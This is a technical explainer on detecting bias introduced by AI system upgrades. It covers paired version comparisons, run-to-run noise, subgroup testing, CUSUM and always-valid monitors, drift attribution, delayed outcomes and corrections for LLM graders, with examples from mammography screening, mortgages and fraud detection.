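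Some evaluations leave out interval cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review, found that of six studies that reported error rates, two counted only cancers found at screening. In the Norwegian data, leaving out interval cancers would have hidden the group in which the upgrade brought no visible gain.

### Old archives and leaked outcomes

Archived cases can differ from current ones. All the Norwegian mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine and were at least six years old when version 2.1 became available in December 2024. A bias that appears only with images from another manufacturer's machines would not show up in this test.

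An archive may also overlap with the new version's training data. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says it trained version 2.1 on more data from more centres, so a hospital that wants to test that version on old images should ask whether the training data included them.

Repeated use also makes an archive's test results less reliable. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, describe a testing programme in Moscow that used a set of 100 examinations. A developer whose software scored an AUC below 0.81 was advised to update it and repeat the test. One product's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91. Some of that gain may be luck, because repeated attempts on a small fixed set favour versions that happen to do well on those cases. The set is now public, so future versions could also be trained on it.

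A language model trained on news published after an event may have learned the outcome, even if it never saw the test question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, studied models that forecast past events as if the events had not yet happened. They measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

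Even partial memory of an outcome can greatly lower the Brier score. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give 60% to an event that did happen, for a score of 0.16. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, a quarter of what it would have been. A new version usually has more recent training data than the old one, so this leakage tends to favour the new version. Leakage can also hide a bias, because it moves forecasts toward the truth on archived questions but not on future ones.

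The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's performance before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after the cutoff. Answers still appeared to have leaked into the training data of four models, probably because the data legitimately contain more information about the period just before the cutoff, which makes models better at forecasting events soon after it.

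An old version can serve as a control if its training data end before any of the test questions were settled. If the new version's Brier score is better than the old one's by 0.05 on questions settled before the new version's training cutoff, but by only 0.02 on later questions, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03. This assumes that, without leakage, both versions' scores would have changed by the same amount between the two periods. If the old version is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overstates the leakage.

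Writing test questions after the event also skews which questions are included. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so a test built from later news will contain fewer questions about it than forecasters would have faced.

### Parallel runs

A parallel run uses new cases, so the images are current and neither version can have trained on them or their outcomes. Hospitals often run the version that does not drive decisions in "shadow mode", with its output hidden from staff. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial of this kind in the British National Health Service (NHS). Live cases also include the current mix of patients and the variation in how staff take images. *A practical guide to the implementation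 of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that older data may lack both.

Running software on live cases can reveal a problem that did not show up in tests on a much larger archive. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 archived mammograms, followed by a shadow run on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The shadow run revealed a shift in the data, and the software needed a new threshold. This trial involved only one version, but a threshold chosen for an upgrade using archived cases could fail in the same way.

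The main drawback is the wait for outcomes. Google's archived cases came with 39 months of follow-up, and no team will want to delay an upgrade that long. Until the outcomes are known, the direction of the disagreements at least shows whether the new version gives a positive result more often than the old one.

A team that can pay to establish outcomes, for example through expert review, can save money by checking only the cases where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, those 100 checks are enough to measure how the bias has changed. They do not measure the new version's total bias, because both versions may make the same errors on the other 900 cases.

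A shadow run also cannot show how people will respond to the new version. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a run cannot directly establish whether the software reduces pathologists' workload. Methods for shadow runs also vary widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance for these trials in healthcare.

### Real flips and run-to-run variation

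The same version of a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some flips are not caused by an upgrade. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command and random sampling switched off. Even so, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% changed on different hardware or serving software. They attribute these changes to rounding errors in the model's arithmetic. Overall accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these runs.

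*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed items. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 items in one set and 8 on a retest, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. Of the other seven, four went from rejected to not rejected, and three went the other way. An analyst who mistook the retest for a new version would have counted seven differences between versions.

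The simplest way to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the upgrade is to run the old version twice on the same cases and count how often its answers differ. If the new version disagrees with the old one clearly more often than that, the upgrade has changed something. To find out which cases have changed, the team has to run both versions several times on each case. A case has probably flipped if the old version gets it right nine times out of ten and the new version only once, but a drop from six to four may be random variation.

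Running each case only a few times can still mislead. Suppose both versions have a 50% chance of getting a case right. With one run each, the case appears to flip half the time. With three runs each, about 31 in 1,000 such cases would look like perfect flips, with one version right every time and the other wrong every time. With five runs each, only about two in 1,000 would.

Repeated runs also make it easier to detect a change in the average. Wang calculated the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. With separate samples and one answer per problem, two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. McNemar's test does not apply directly to averages, and Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test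 instead. In the paired form of this test, an analyst randomly swaps the old and new labels within each case, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from repeated runs. Across 16 models and 99 programming problems, they could narrow a confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The two results are compatible because Zhou and Wen looked at the scores of single models, where most of the uncertainty comes from which problems the test includes. In a paired comparison, much of that uncertainty cancels, and run-to-run noise makes up more of what is left.

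Noise varies with the model and the test, so a team should measure it for both versions. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, ran every model three times under each condition. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 percentage points. The Arabic language model *Jais 3* (2026) varied by less than 1 point on almost 90% of results, but by up to 4.2 points on a test with only 100 questions.

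### Searching for bias in subgroups

A better overall result can hide harm to some groups, so analysts repeat the paired comparison within groups, such as age bands, ethnic groups or makes of scanner. They usually need archived cases for this because studies of live cases tend to be too small, as *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* notes in its analysis of 306,839 mammograms. Analysts should choose the groups before they look at the results, because in any large dataset some group will look bad by chance.

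The Norwegian study shows a pattern that is worth testing on another archive but does not establish a bias. Among cancers found at screening, 36 tumours of grade 1 or 2 rose to the top score after the upgrade and 4 fell from it. Among grade 3 tumours, which tend to be the most aggressive, 9 rose and 6 fell. The upgrade seems to have helped mostly with less dangerous cancers, and a contrast this strong would arise only about 2% of the time if grade made no difference. But Larsen and colleagues also listed tumour size, lymph node involvement, molecular subtype and appearance on the mammogram, so a reader can pick out the most striking contrast after seeing the results.

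Testing many groups can produce false alarms even when the groups are chosen in advance. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and none has a bias, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each of 20 groups is tested at the 0.25% level. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

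Other methods suit larger searches. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes to limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, which allows a few mistakes so that the audit can detect more disparities. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) resample the data to calculate bounds on the disparity in many groups at once, so an auditor can also certify that the system performs adequately for a group.

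Kübler and colleagues find the task with the strongest excess of negative flips, then simulate what the strongest excess would be if every flip were equally likely to go either way. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The excess on the worst task was harder to explain by chance (p = 0.014), but this is only suggestive because they tested more than a dozen model variants.

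A search can find only biases that are large enough for the size of the group. Under the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for their test, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = k × disagreement rate / (net shift)²,

where the net shift is the share of cases that change one way minus the share that change the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift in either direction, k is 7.8 for a single group at the 5% level and about 15 for each of 20 groups with the Bonferroni correction. If the versions disagree on 10% of cases, the requirements are:

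| Net shift | Cases needed, one group | Cases needed in each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 310 | about 600 |
| 2 percentage points | about 2,000 | about 3,700 |
| 1 percentage point | about 7,800 | about 15,000 |

Only cases with the relevant outcome count toward the required sample size. To detect a 5-point shift in the rate of missed cancers, a team needs 310 cancers from the group. In the Norwegian data, where 0.8% of examinations were followed by a cancer diagnosis, that would take about 39,000 examinations.

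Minority groups rarely provide enough cases to detect a bias this way. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney injury dataset in which only 508 of 20,413 patients were Asian. A random sample of 511 patients would include about 13 Asian patients, and if the two versions disagreed on 10% of cases, they would differ on one or two of those 13. Even if all the changes went in the same direction, the exact test would need at least six changed cases to reach the 5% significance level, or ten if 20 groups were tested. A bias in a group this small is likely to go unnoticed until outcomes accumulate after the switch.

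## How do incoming outcomes reveal a bias that testing missed?

Once a new version is in use, outcomes arrive for cases that were not in any archive. The simplest way to use them is to compare the number of events so far with the number the system predicted. The predicted number is the sum of the stated probabilities, so 400 cases with a stated risk of 10% should produce about 40 events.

Suppose the new version predicts a 10% risk for a group whose true risk is 15%. After 100 cases, there will be about 5 more events than predicted, but chance alone typically moves the count by 3. After 400 cases, there will be about 20 more than predicted, and chance typically moves the count by only 6. The excess grows in proportion to the number of cases, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a persistent bias can eventually be distinguished from chance.

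A gap between predicted and observed outcomes can have more than one cause, though. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions for LACE+, a model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio fluctuated without a trend for two and a half years and then may have started to fall. A falling ratio could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the predictions were becoming too high. The ratio can also stay close to 1 when predictions are wrong, because errors in different risk ranges can cancel out.

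Testing the gap for statistical significance whenever new outcomes arrive produces false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. An analyst who tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With daily tests, a false alarm within the year is almost certain, as Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*. If the analyst instead retests all the data so far, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because successive tests overlap, but it still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests and 37% after 100.

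### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running score designed for continuous watching. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection, and Steiner and colleagues adapted it to surgical deaths in 2000. For a system that states a 10% risk, and a team that wants to know if the true rate is 15%, it works as follows:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. For each event, add ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405.
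3. For each non-event, add ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057.
4. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a level chosen in advance, here 4.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives these weights for yes/no outcomes. Each weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the outcome's probability at an event rate of 15% divided by its probability at 10%. One event followed by seven non-events leaves the sum almost unchanged, so the sum tends to climb when more than about 12% of cases are events.

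At a true rate of 15%, the mean gain per case is 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057, or about 0.012. Dividing the alarm level of 4 by this gain gives roughly 330 cases until the alarm. The actual average for a sum that starts at zero is nearer 260, because the floor at zero cancels some of the downward steps. At a true rate of 10%, the sum loses about 0.011 per case on average and spends most of its time near zero, but chance alone will occasionally carry it to the alarm level.

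The choice of alarm level is a trade between speed and false alarms. For this example, the approximate averages are:

| Alarm level | Cases until a true alarm (rate 15%) | Cases until a false alarm (rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 260 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 340 | 15,500 |

Raising the alarm level by one point delays detection by about 80 cases but makes false alarms about a third as frequent. At level 4, a hospital with 500 relevant cases a year could expect a false alarm about every 11 years. A company with 500 cases a day could expect one about every 11 days, so it would want a much higher level.

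The floor at zero prevents a long good record from hiding a new fault. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that the floor allows quick detection even when a deterioration follows a series of good results. Without the floor, 1,000 well-calibrated cases would take the sum to about −11, and after a change to 15% the sum would need nearly 900 more cases to return to zero.

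This chart detects only an excess of events. Detecting a version that overstates risk requires a second sum that tests for too few events, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. To watch for a true rate of 5% where the system states 10%, the team would add 0.054 to the second sum for each non-event and subtract 0.693 for each event.

Most systems give each case its own probability, p. The risk-adjusted CUSUM therefore tests whether the odds of an event have changed by a fixed factor, R. Each event adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) to the running sum, and each non-event adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is negative if R is above 1. For example, a rise in risk from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.59. With that R, an event adds 0.405 for a patient at 10% risk but only 0.205 for a patient at 50% risk, because the second patient's event is less surprising.

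If a system gives only yes/no answers, a team can chart one kind of error at a time. In the earlier 1,000-case example, false positives rose from 5% to 7% of cases while all errors fell from 10% to 8%, so a chart of all errors would miss the increase in false positives. A chart set to detect a false-positive rate of 7% would gain about 0.0038 per case. Dividing the alarm level of 4 by this gain, as before, gives about 1,060 cases to reach the alarm.

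### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm, whereas an always-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

One such test uses the same weights as the CUSUM but multiplies instead of adding. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after each event and by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 after each non-event. If the true rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem that Ville published in 1939 shows that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An analyst who raises the alarm at 20 can therefore check after every case and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

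The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so on a log scale this test is a CUSUM with an alarm level of 3 and no floor. If the true rate is 15% from the start, the test takes about 250 cases on average to reach the alarm, compared with 180 for the CUSUM. But it has only a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm, while the CUSUM raises one every 1,800 cases.

Without a floor, a test that starts long before a change takes longer to detect it. If the rate changes to 15% only after 1,000 well-calibrated cases, the stake has shrunk so much that the test needs about 1,140 more cases to detect the change. Because an upgrade has a known date, a team can avoid this delay by starting a new test on the day of the switch. The team can also run a CUSUM alongside it to catch changes that begin later.

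Farran proposes a monitor, PITMonitor, for when the start date is unknown. It divides the initial stake among all possible start dates, giving less to later ones, and adds up the results. It raises an alarm only when calibration changes, so a version that has always overstated risk by the same amount will not trigger it. After an alarm, it estimates when the change began. A team could run this monitor through an upgrade to see whether the new version's calibration differs from the old one's.

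Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of drift. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor's detection rates were competitive with the best existing methods, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the range of inputs. This is a weakness for monitoring upgrades, which often introduce errors in a particular group. A long stable history also slows detection, because the monitor takes longer to adjust from the earlier pattern to the new one.

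### A moving calibration curve

A single running sum shows that something has changed but not which predicted risks are wrong. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) tracks the whole calibration curve, which relates predicted to actual risk, and revises it as each patient's outcome arrives.

Their method revises the curve with online stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that reduces the latest error. In the simplest version, if the curve puts a patient's actual risk at 25% and the event happens, the error is 0.75, and a step size of 0.01 raises the curve's intercept by 0.0075. If the event does not happen, the intercept falls by 0.0025. These steps balance, and the curve settles, when 25% of such patients have the event. Larger steps let the curve follow changes faster but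 make it noisier.

A drift detector then checks for growing miscalibration in an adaptive sliding window of recent cases. The window grows while the errors are stable. When errors in the recent part differ clearly from those in the older part, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older data. The team can use the remaining cases to update the model.

Davis and colleagues report that the system accurately detected drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it proposed consisted mostly of data from after the drift began. That is good enough when patients or treatment change gradually, because the change has no exact starting point. After an upgrade, the team knows when the change happened and should remove any cases that the old version scored, since those errors came from a different model.

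The right window size depends on how fast conditions change and how much data an update needs. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients. A smaller window would have followed the pandemic more closely but might have contained too few patients to refit the model.

Adaptive windows can also raise false alarms. Farran notes that ADWIN, a widely used version, limits the chance of a false alarm within one window but not over an unlimited stream. It makes more comparisons the longer it runs, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows.

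### Newer monitors for deployed systems

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends the risk-adjusted CUSUM to detect changes in the calibration slope as well as the intercept. The method uses separate charts for predicted risks that are too low, too high, too extreme or not extreme enough. To adjust the alarm level to the mix of cases, it simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities thousands of times at each step and sets the level so that a calibrated system would exceed it with a fixed, small probability.

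In simulations that checked one case at a time, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step, calibrated predictions triggered an alarm after 225 to 234 cases on average, and miscalibrated predictions after 28 to 43. Detection took far fewer cases than in the 10% example, partly because the changes were larger (a doubling or halving of the odds, or of the slope) and partly because the stated probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Franck and colleagues also tuned each chart to the exact fault it had to find, which no team can do in practice.

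They then tested the method on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained and recalibrated it without any images of birds or planes. The chart for overly extreme predictions gave no alarm for 3,500 images, then raised one 33 images after birds and planes began to appear, even with the false-alarm chance set to 1 in 100,000 per image. Only two of the four charts detected the change, so a team that does not know what fault to expect should run all four and allow for the extra false alarms.

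A less demanding method sorts cases into risk groups and keeps four running totals for each: observed events, expected events, their variance and the number of cases. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) uses these totals to test calibration without going back to individual records. In simulations with ten groups, the test's false-alarm rate stayed near 5% even when the monitored patients had a different mix of risks from the reference group. After 2,000 patients, it detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs. These rates apply to a single test. The paper suggests restarting the totals each month or quarter to follow drift, but twelve monthly tests at 5% would again give a 46% annual chance of a false alarm.

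Some systems change version so often that every monitor has to work across upgrades. In the simulations in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), continual retraining could improve a model's ranking without raising the monitor's false-alarm rate above that for a fixed model. But recalibrating once was not enough, because tree-based models drifted out of calibration again as retraining continued.

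#### Separating the level from the slope

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitors models that predict whether homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the models predict too few early repayments. Correcting this requires a new intercept, but the error does not mean that the models have become worse at identifying which loans will be repaid early.

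Xu measures the calibration slope separately from the intercept by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and looking only at which loans were repaid. Suppose one loan has a stated risk of 10% (odds of 1/9) and another 20% (odds of 1/4), and exactly one of them is repaid early. With a slope of 1, the chance that it was the riskier loan is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/9), or 69%. If a refinancing wave doubles both odds, only the intercept changes, and the chance is still 69% because the factor of two cancels. If the slope falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%.

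The data covered 1.3 million American loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac between 1999 and 2025. Xu monitored one model that was refitted every January and others that stayed frozen, using a sample of 20,000 loans each month. For the final test period, January 2016 to August 2025, Xu ran two monitors, each with an alarm level of 20. The first was an always-valid test for a low slope, and it raised no alarm for the refitted model or for one frozen in 2015. The second tracked the level and first raised an alarm in January 2018, for both models. It adds up the evidence from every possible starting month, so its chance of ever raising a false alarm isn't limited to 5%, as the first monitor's is.

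The level monitor ignored intercepts within 0.10 of zero. For a stated risk of 10%, this tolerates true risks between about 9.1% and 10.9%. Some tolerance is sensible because, with enough data, a test can detect a bias too small to matter.

Monthly AUC can be noisy, so a single month's fall is weak evidence that a new version ranks cases worse. With the slope held fixed, Xu reproduced 78% of the variance in the refitted model's monthly AUC between 2004 and 2015 from random variation in which loans ended early, together with the real changes in the loans and the number of repayments. The 95% interval is wide (57% to 100%).

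### Was it the upgrade?

A change in the cases a system handles can look like a bad upgrade. Vanderbilt used a model called VSAIL to identify patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. Davis, Walsh and Matheny measured how many patients staff had to screen for each true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, but it jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was still 22. If the hospital had also installed a new version that month, the overall figures would have made the new version look far worse than the old one.

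Monitoring statistics alone may not be enough to distinguish changes that happen at the same time. Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues simulated data on deaths after lung transplants and compared two ways to detect a change. The first tests the calibration intercept and slope, and the second refits the model and compares its coefficients. The first tended to detect changes sooner, but neither worked well when the overall death rate and the effect of one predictor changed together.

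#### A version stamp on every output

To trace a bias to the change that caused it, a team first needs a record of which version produced each output. The record should cover every kind of change to the system, not only new weights. When several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code in spring 2026, the team can then compare the cases that each one affected.

A stamp also prevents mistakes when outcomes arrive late. If a biopsy result comes back in June for a scan that the old version read in April, the result belongs in the old version's record. Sorting results by arrival date would mix the two versions' results for months after the switch and make any new bias look smaller and more gradual than it was.

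#### A random share on the old version

After the switch, the team can keep a random share of cases on the old version to learn how it would have handled the new cases, which a version stamp cannot show. Both groups then contain the same mix of cases and are subject to the same changes in practice, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the version.

For example, suppose both versions predict an average risk of 10%. After the switch, the observed rate is 15% among cases on the new version and 12% among cases kept on the old one. The new version underestimates risk by 5 points and the old one by 2, so the upgrade accounts for 3 points of the error. Without the cases kept on the old version, the team would attribute all 5 points to the upgrade.

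This comparison takes longer when the group kept on the old version is small. With 1,000 cases on each version, the 3-point difference is about twice its standard error. If only 10% of cases stay on the old version, the team needs about 5,100 cases in total for the same precision, instead of 2,000. A team may still prefer the smaller group, because fewer people then receive the version the team expects to be worse.

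Randomly assigning separate groups to the old and new versions lets the team compare the versions together with the decisions they lead to. Running both versions on every case would need fewer cases, as in the paired tests before the switch, but if staff see only the new version's output, the outcomes reflect decisions made with that version. The team should usually randomise patients or users rather than single cases, so that nobody alternates between versions, and account for this grouping when calculating the uncertainty.

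Teams tend to watch such comparisons as results come in, which inflates false alarms, as repeated tests on one version do. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effects and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while always-valid tests kept the rate below 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) developed p-values that stay valid when people monitor A/B tests continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial Adobe service that uses intervals with the same guarantee, which shows that the method is practical at scale.

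#### A staggered rollout

If a hospital group cannot assign patients at random, it can upgrade its sites at different times. The sites may differ to begin with, so the analyst compares how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

| Observed minus stated risk | Before March | After March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that upgraded in March | 1 point | 6 points | +5 points |
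| Sites still on the old version | 2 points | 4 points | +2 points |

The estimated effect of the upgrade is 5 − 2 = 3 points. This assumes that, without the upgrade, both groups of sites would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if, for instance, only the March sites opened a new clinic. Later upgrades provide a check. If half of the remaining sites switch in June and their gap also rises by about 3 points relative to the half still on the old version, a local coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. Choosing at random which sites switch first also makes such a coincidence less likely.

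Xu's mortgage study is a less controlled example of attribution. For each starting month, one of its monitors calculates an interval for the calibration slope from all data since that month, and it raises an alarm when two intervals no longer overlap. In January 2005, at the first refit after monitoring began, it signalled a rise in the refitted model's slope. The interval from January's data alone started at 0.765, while the interval from all data since August 2004 ended at 0.729. A model frozen in 2003 showed no such rise, and in March 2005 the monitor signalled a fall in that model's slope.

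The contrast suggests that the refit caused the rise, which was an improvement because the slope had been well below 1. But this is only one event, and the monitor raised false alarms in about 6% of simulated runs with a constant slope. In a later run, the monitor signalled another rise for the refitted model in August 2019, seven months after the most recent refit.

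## What can be done when outcomes are late, missing or altered by the system?

Many organisations learn the outcome only for cases that their system flags. A fraud team, for example, investigates the payments that its software flags and lets the rest through. The team can count false positives, but it may learn of a false negative only if a customer complains.

Suppose the system flags 1,000 of 10,000 payments, and investigators find that 800 of those are fraudulent. Those 800 are the only frauds they know about, so the system appears to have caught them all. To estimate how many it missed, the team can investigate a random sample of the other 9,000 payments. If 6 of 300 sampled payments are fraudulent, that is 2% of the sample, which implies about 180 missed frauds among the 9,000. The system would then have caught 800 of about 980 frauds, or about 82%.

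This estimate is rough because it is based on six cases. Its standard error is 9,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98/300), or about 73 misses, and an exact 95% interval is about 65 to 390. The share of frauds caught could therefore be anywhere from 67% to 92%.

Without an audit, an upgrade that makes the system flag too few payments can look like an improvement. If the new version flags only 850 of the same payments and 750 of them are fraudulent, the share of correct flags rises from 80% to 88%, but 50 more frauds go through. Such changes are hard to detect even with an audit. The team would have to audit about 1,100 unflagged payments for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 2% to 4%.

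The team can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 unflagged payments score just below the threshold and contain 140 of the 180 misses, while the other 8,000 contain 40. Auditing 150 from each group cuts the standard error from 73 to about 54. The team must then weight each result by the number of payments it represents, about 7 near the threshold and 53 elsewhere. After an upgrade, payments that only the old version would have flagged are also worth oversampling. The lowest scores still need some checks, because a new version can give a very low score to a payment it should have flagged.

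Some audits require changing some decisions as well as checking them. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so to audit those refusals it would have to lend to a few such applicants at random and accept some losses.

Counting missed cases that surface later can greatly lower a system's measured accuracy. The NHS study of Google's mammography software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reports a sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) of 91.3% for the 876 cancers that screening had found. Over 39 months of follow-up, the researchers also counted 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screening round. The software had flagged only a quarter of these, so its sensitivity for all 2,001 cancers was 54.1%. It missed about 920 cancers, though some were probably not yet visible. An evaluation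 limited to cancers found at screening would have left out more than 840 of those misses.

Even this follow-up had gaps. Local records of interval cancers were incomplete, so the researchers added known cases at random until each service matched its reported rate. They also excluded women who had neither a later screening nor a cancer diagnosis, which they acknowledge may have removed some underserved women. A random audit does not solve this problem if the system works worst for the people who are hardest to follow up.

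### Combining machine grades with human ones

Many outputs of language models, such as answers to customers, have no outcome until somebody grades them. Human grading is expensive, so teams often use a second language model as the grader. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average machine grade with a small number of human grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for yes/no grades:

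corrected share = share the machine accepts − (machine's share − humans' share, on a sample that both have graded).

For example, suppose a machine grader accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 400, it accepts 40 answers that humans reject and rejects 8 that humans accept. It therefore overstates the acceptance rate by about 32 in 400, or 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62%.

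The correction removes the grader's bias however poor the grader is, but a poor grader makes the result less precise. The variance has two parts, one from the machine grades and one from the differences between machine and human grades:

0.70 × 0.30/10,000 + (0.12 − 0.08²)/400,

where 0.12 is the share of answers on which the two disagree. The standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 400 human grades alone. The team would need about 770 human grades to reach the same precision without the machine. If the machine disagreed with humans on a quarter of the answers, it would bring no benefit.

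The 8-point correction, like any correction fitted to an old version, can mislead after an upgrade. If a stricter grader accepts 60% of the same answers, the team will subtract 8 points and report 52% unless it measures the grader's bias again. Upgrades can change grades this much, as GPT-5 mini did in the search-grading study.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes to detect such changes with anchors, a set of answers that humans have already graded. The current grader regrades them repeatedly while it works. Because the anchors and their human grades never change, a lasting shift in the gap between machine and human grades must come from the grader. Li monitors this gap with an always-valid test and runs a second test for a fall in the quality of new answers.

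Li tried this on two collections of human-graded text, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which raised most average grades by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on the first collection and 50 of 60 on the second. Detection typically took about 500 new answers. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 answers, the test detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

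The test raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs that contained no change. An ordinary significance test, repeated on a rolling window after every regrading, did so in 75% of runs on the first collection and 67% on the second.

That grader change was easy to attribute, because a more generous grader cannot trigger an alarm for falling quality. So Li also gave the original grader a stricter prompt, which made the answers seem to get worse. If the quality alarm came first, Li's rule waited for up to 300 more answers before attributing the alarm to the system. With this delay, the rule correctly attributed the alarm to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first collection and in every run on the second.

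When both alarms occur close together, the rule is always to attribute them to the grader. The team can therefore miss a real decline in the system at the same time until it has remeasured the grader's bias. Anchors also cannot show whether an unchanged grader overrates the style of a new version of the system. To find that out, the team needs fresh human grades of the new version's answers.

Quality can also fall on just one topic. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while separate monitors for each topic detected it in some runs.

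### Early signals while outcomes are pending

If outcomes take years to arrive, a team can still monitor the system's outputs and see immediately how many cases exceed the threshold and whether the distribution of scores has shifted.

Researchers in the NHS study used the recall rate, the share of women whom the software would call back for further tests. They chose a threshold for each of two London screening services from older images, mostly from 2016, and began the shadow run in late 2023. After about two weeks, the software's recall rates were far above those of the first human reader, so they raised the thresholds:

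| | Software | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the software's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. The new threshold only just achieved this at the first service, and at the second the software's rate was still more than 5 points above the reader's.

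The software's weights had not changed. The researchers blame several differences between 2016 and 2023, including newer mammography machines, readers who recalled fewer healthy women, and a different mix of cases. In the archived images, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

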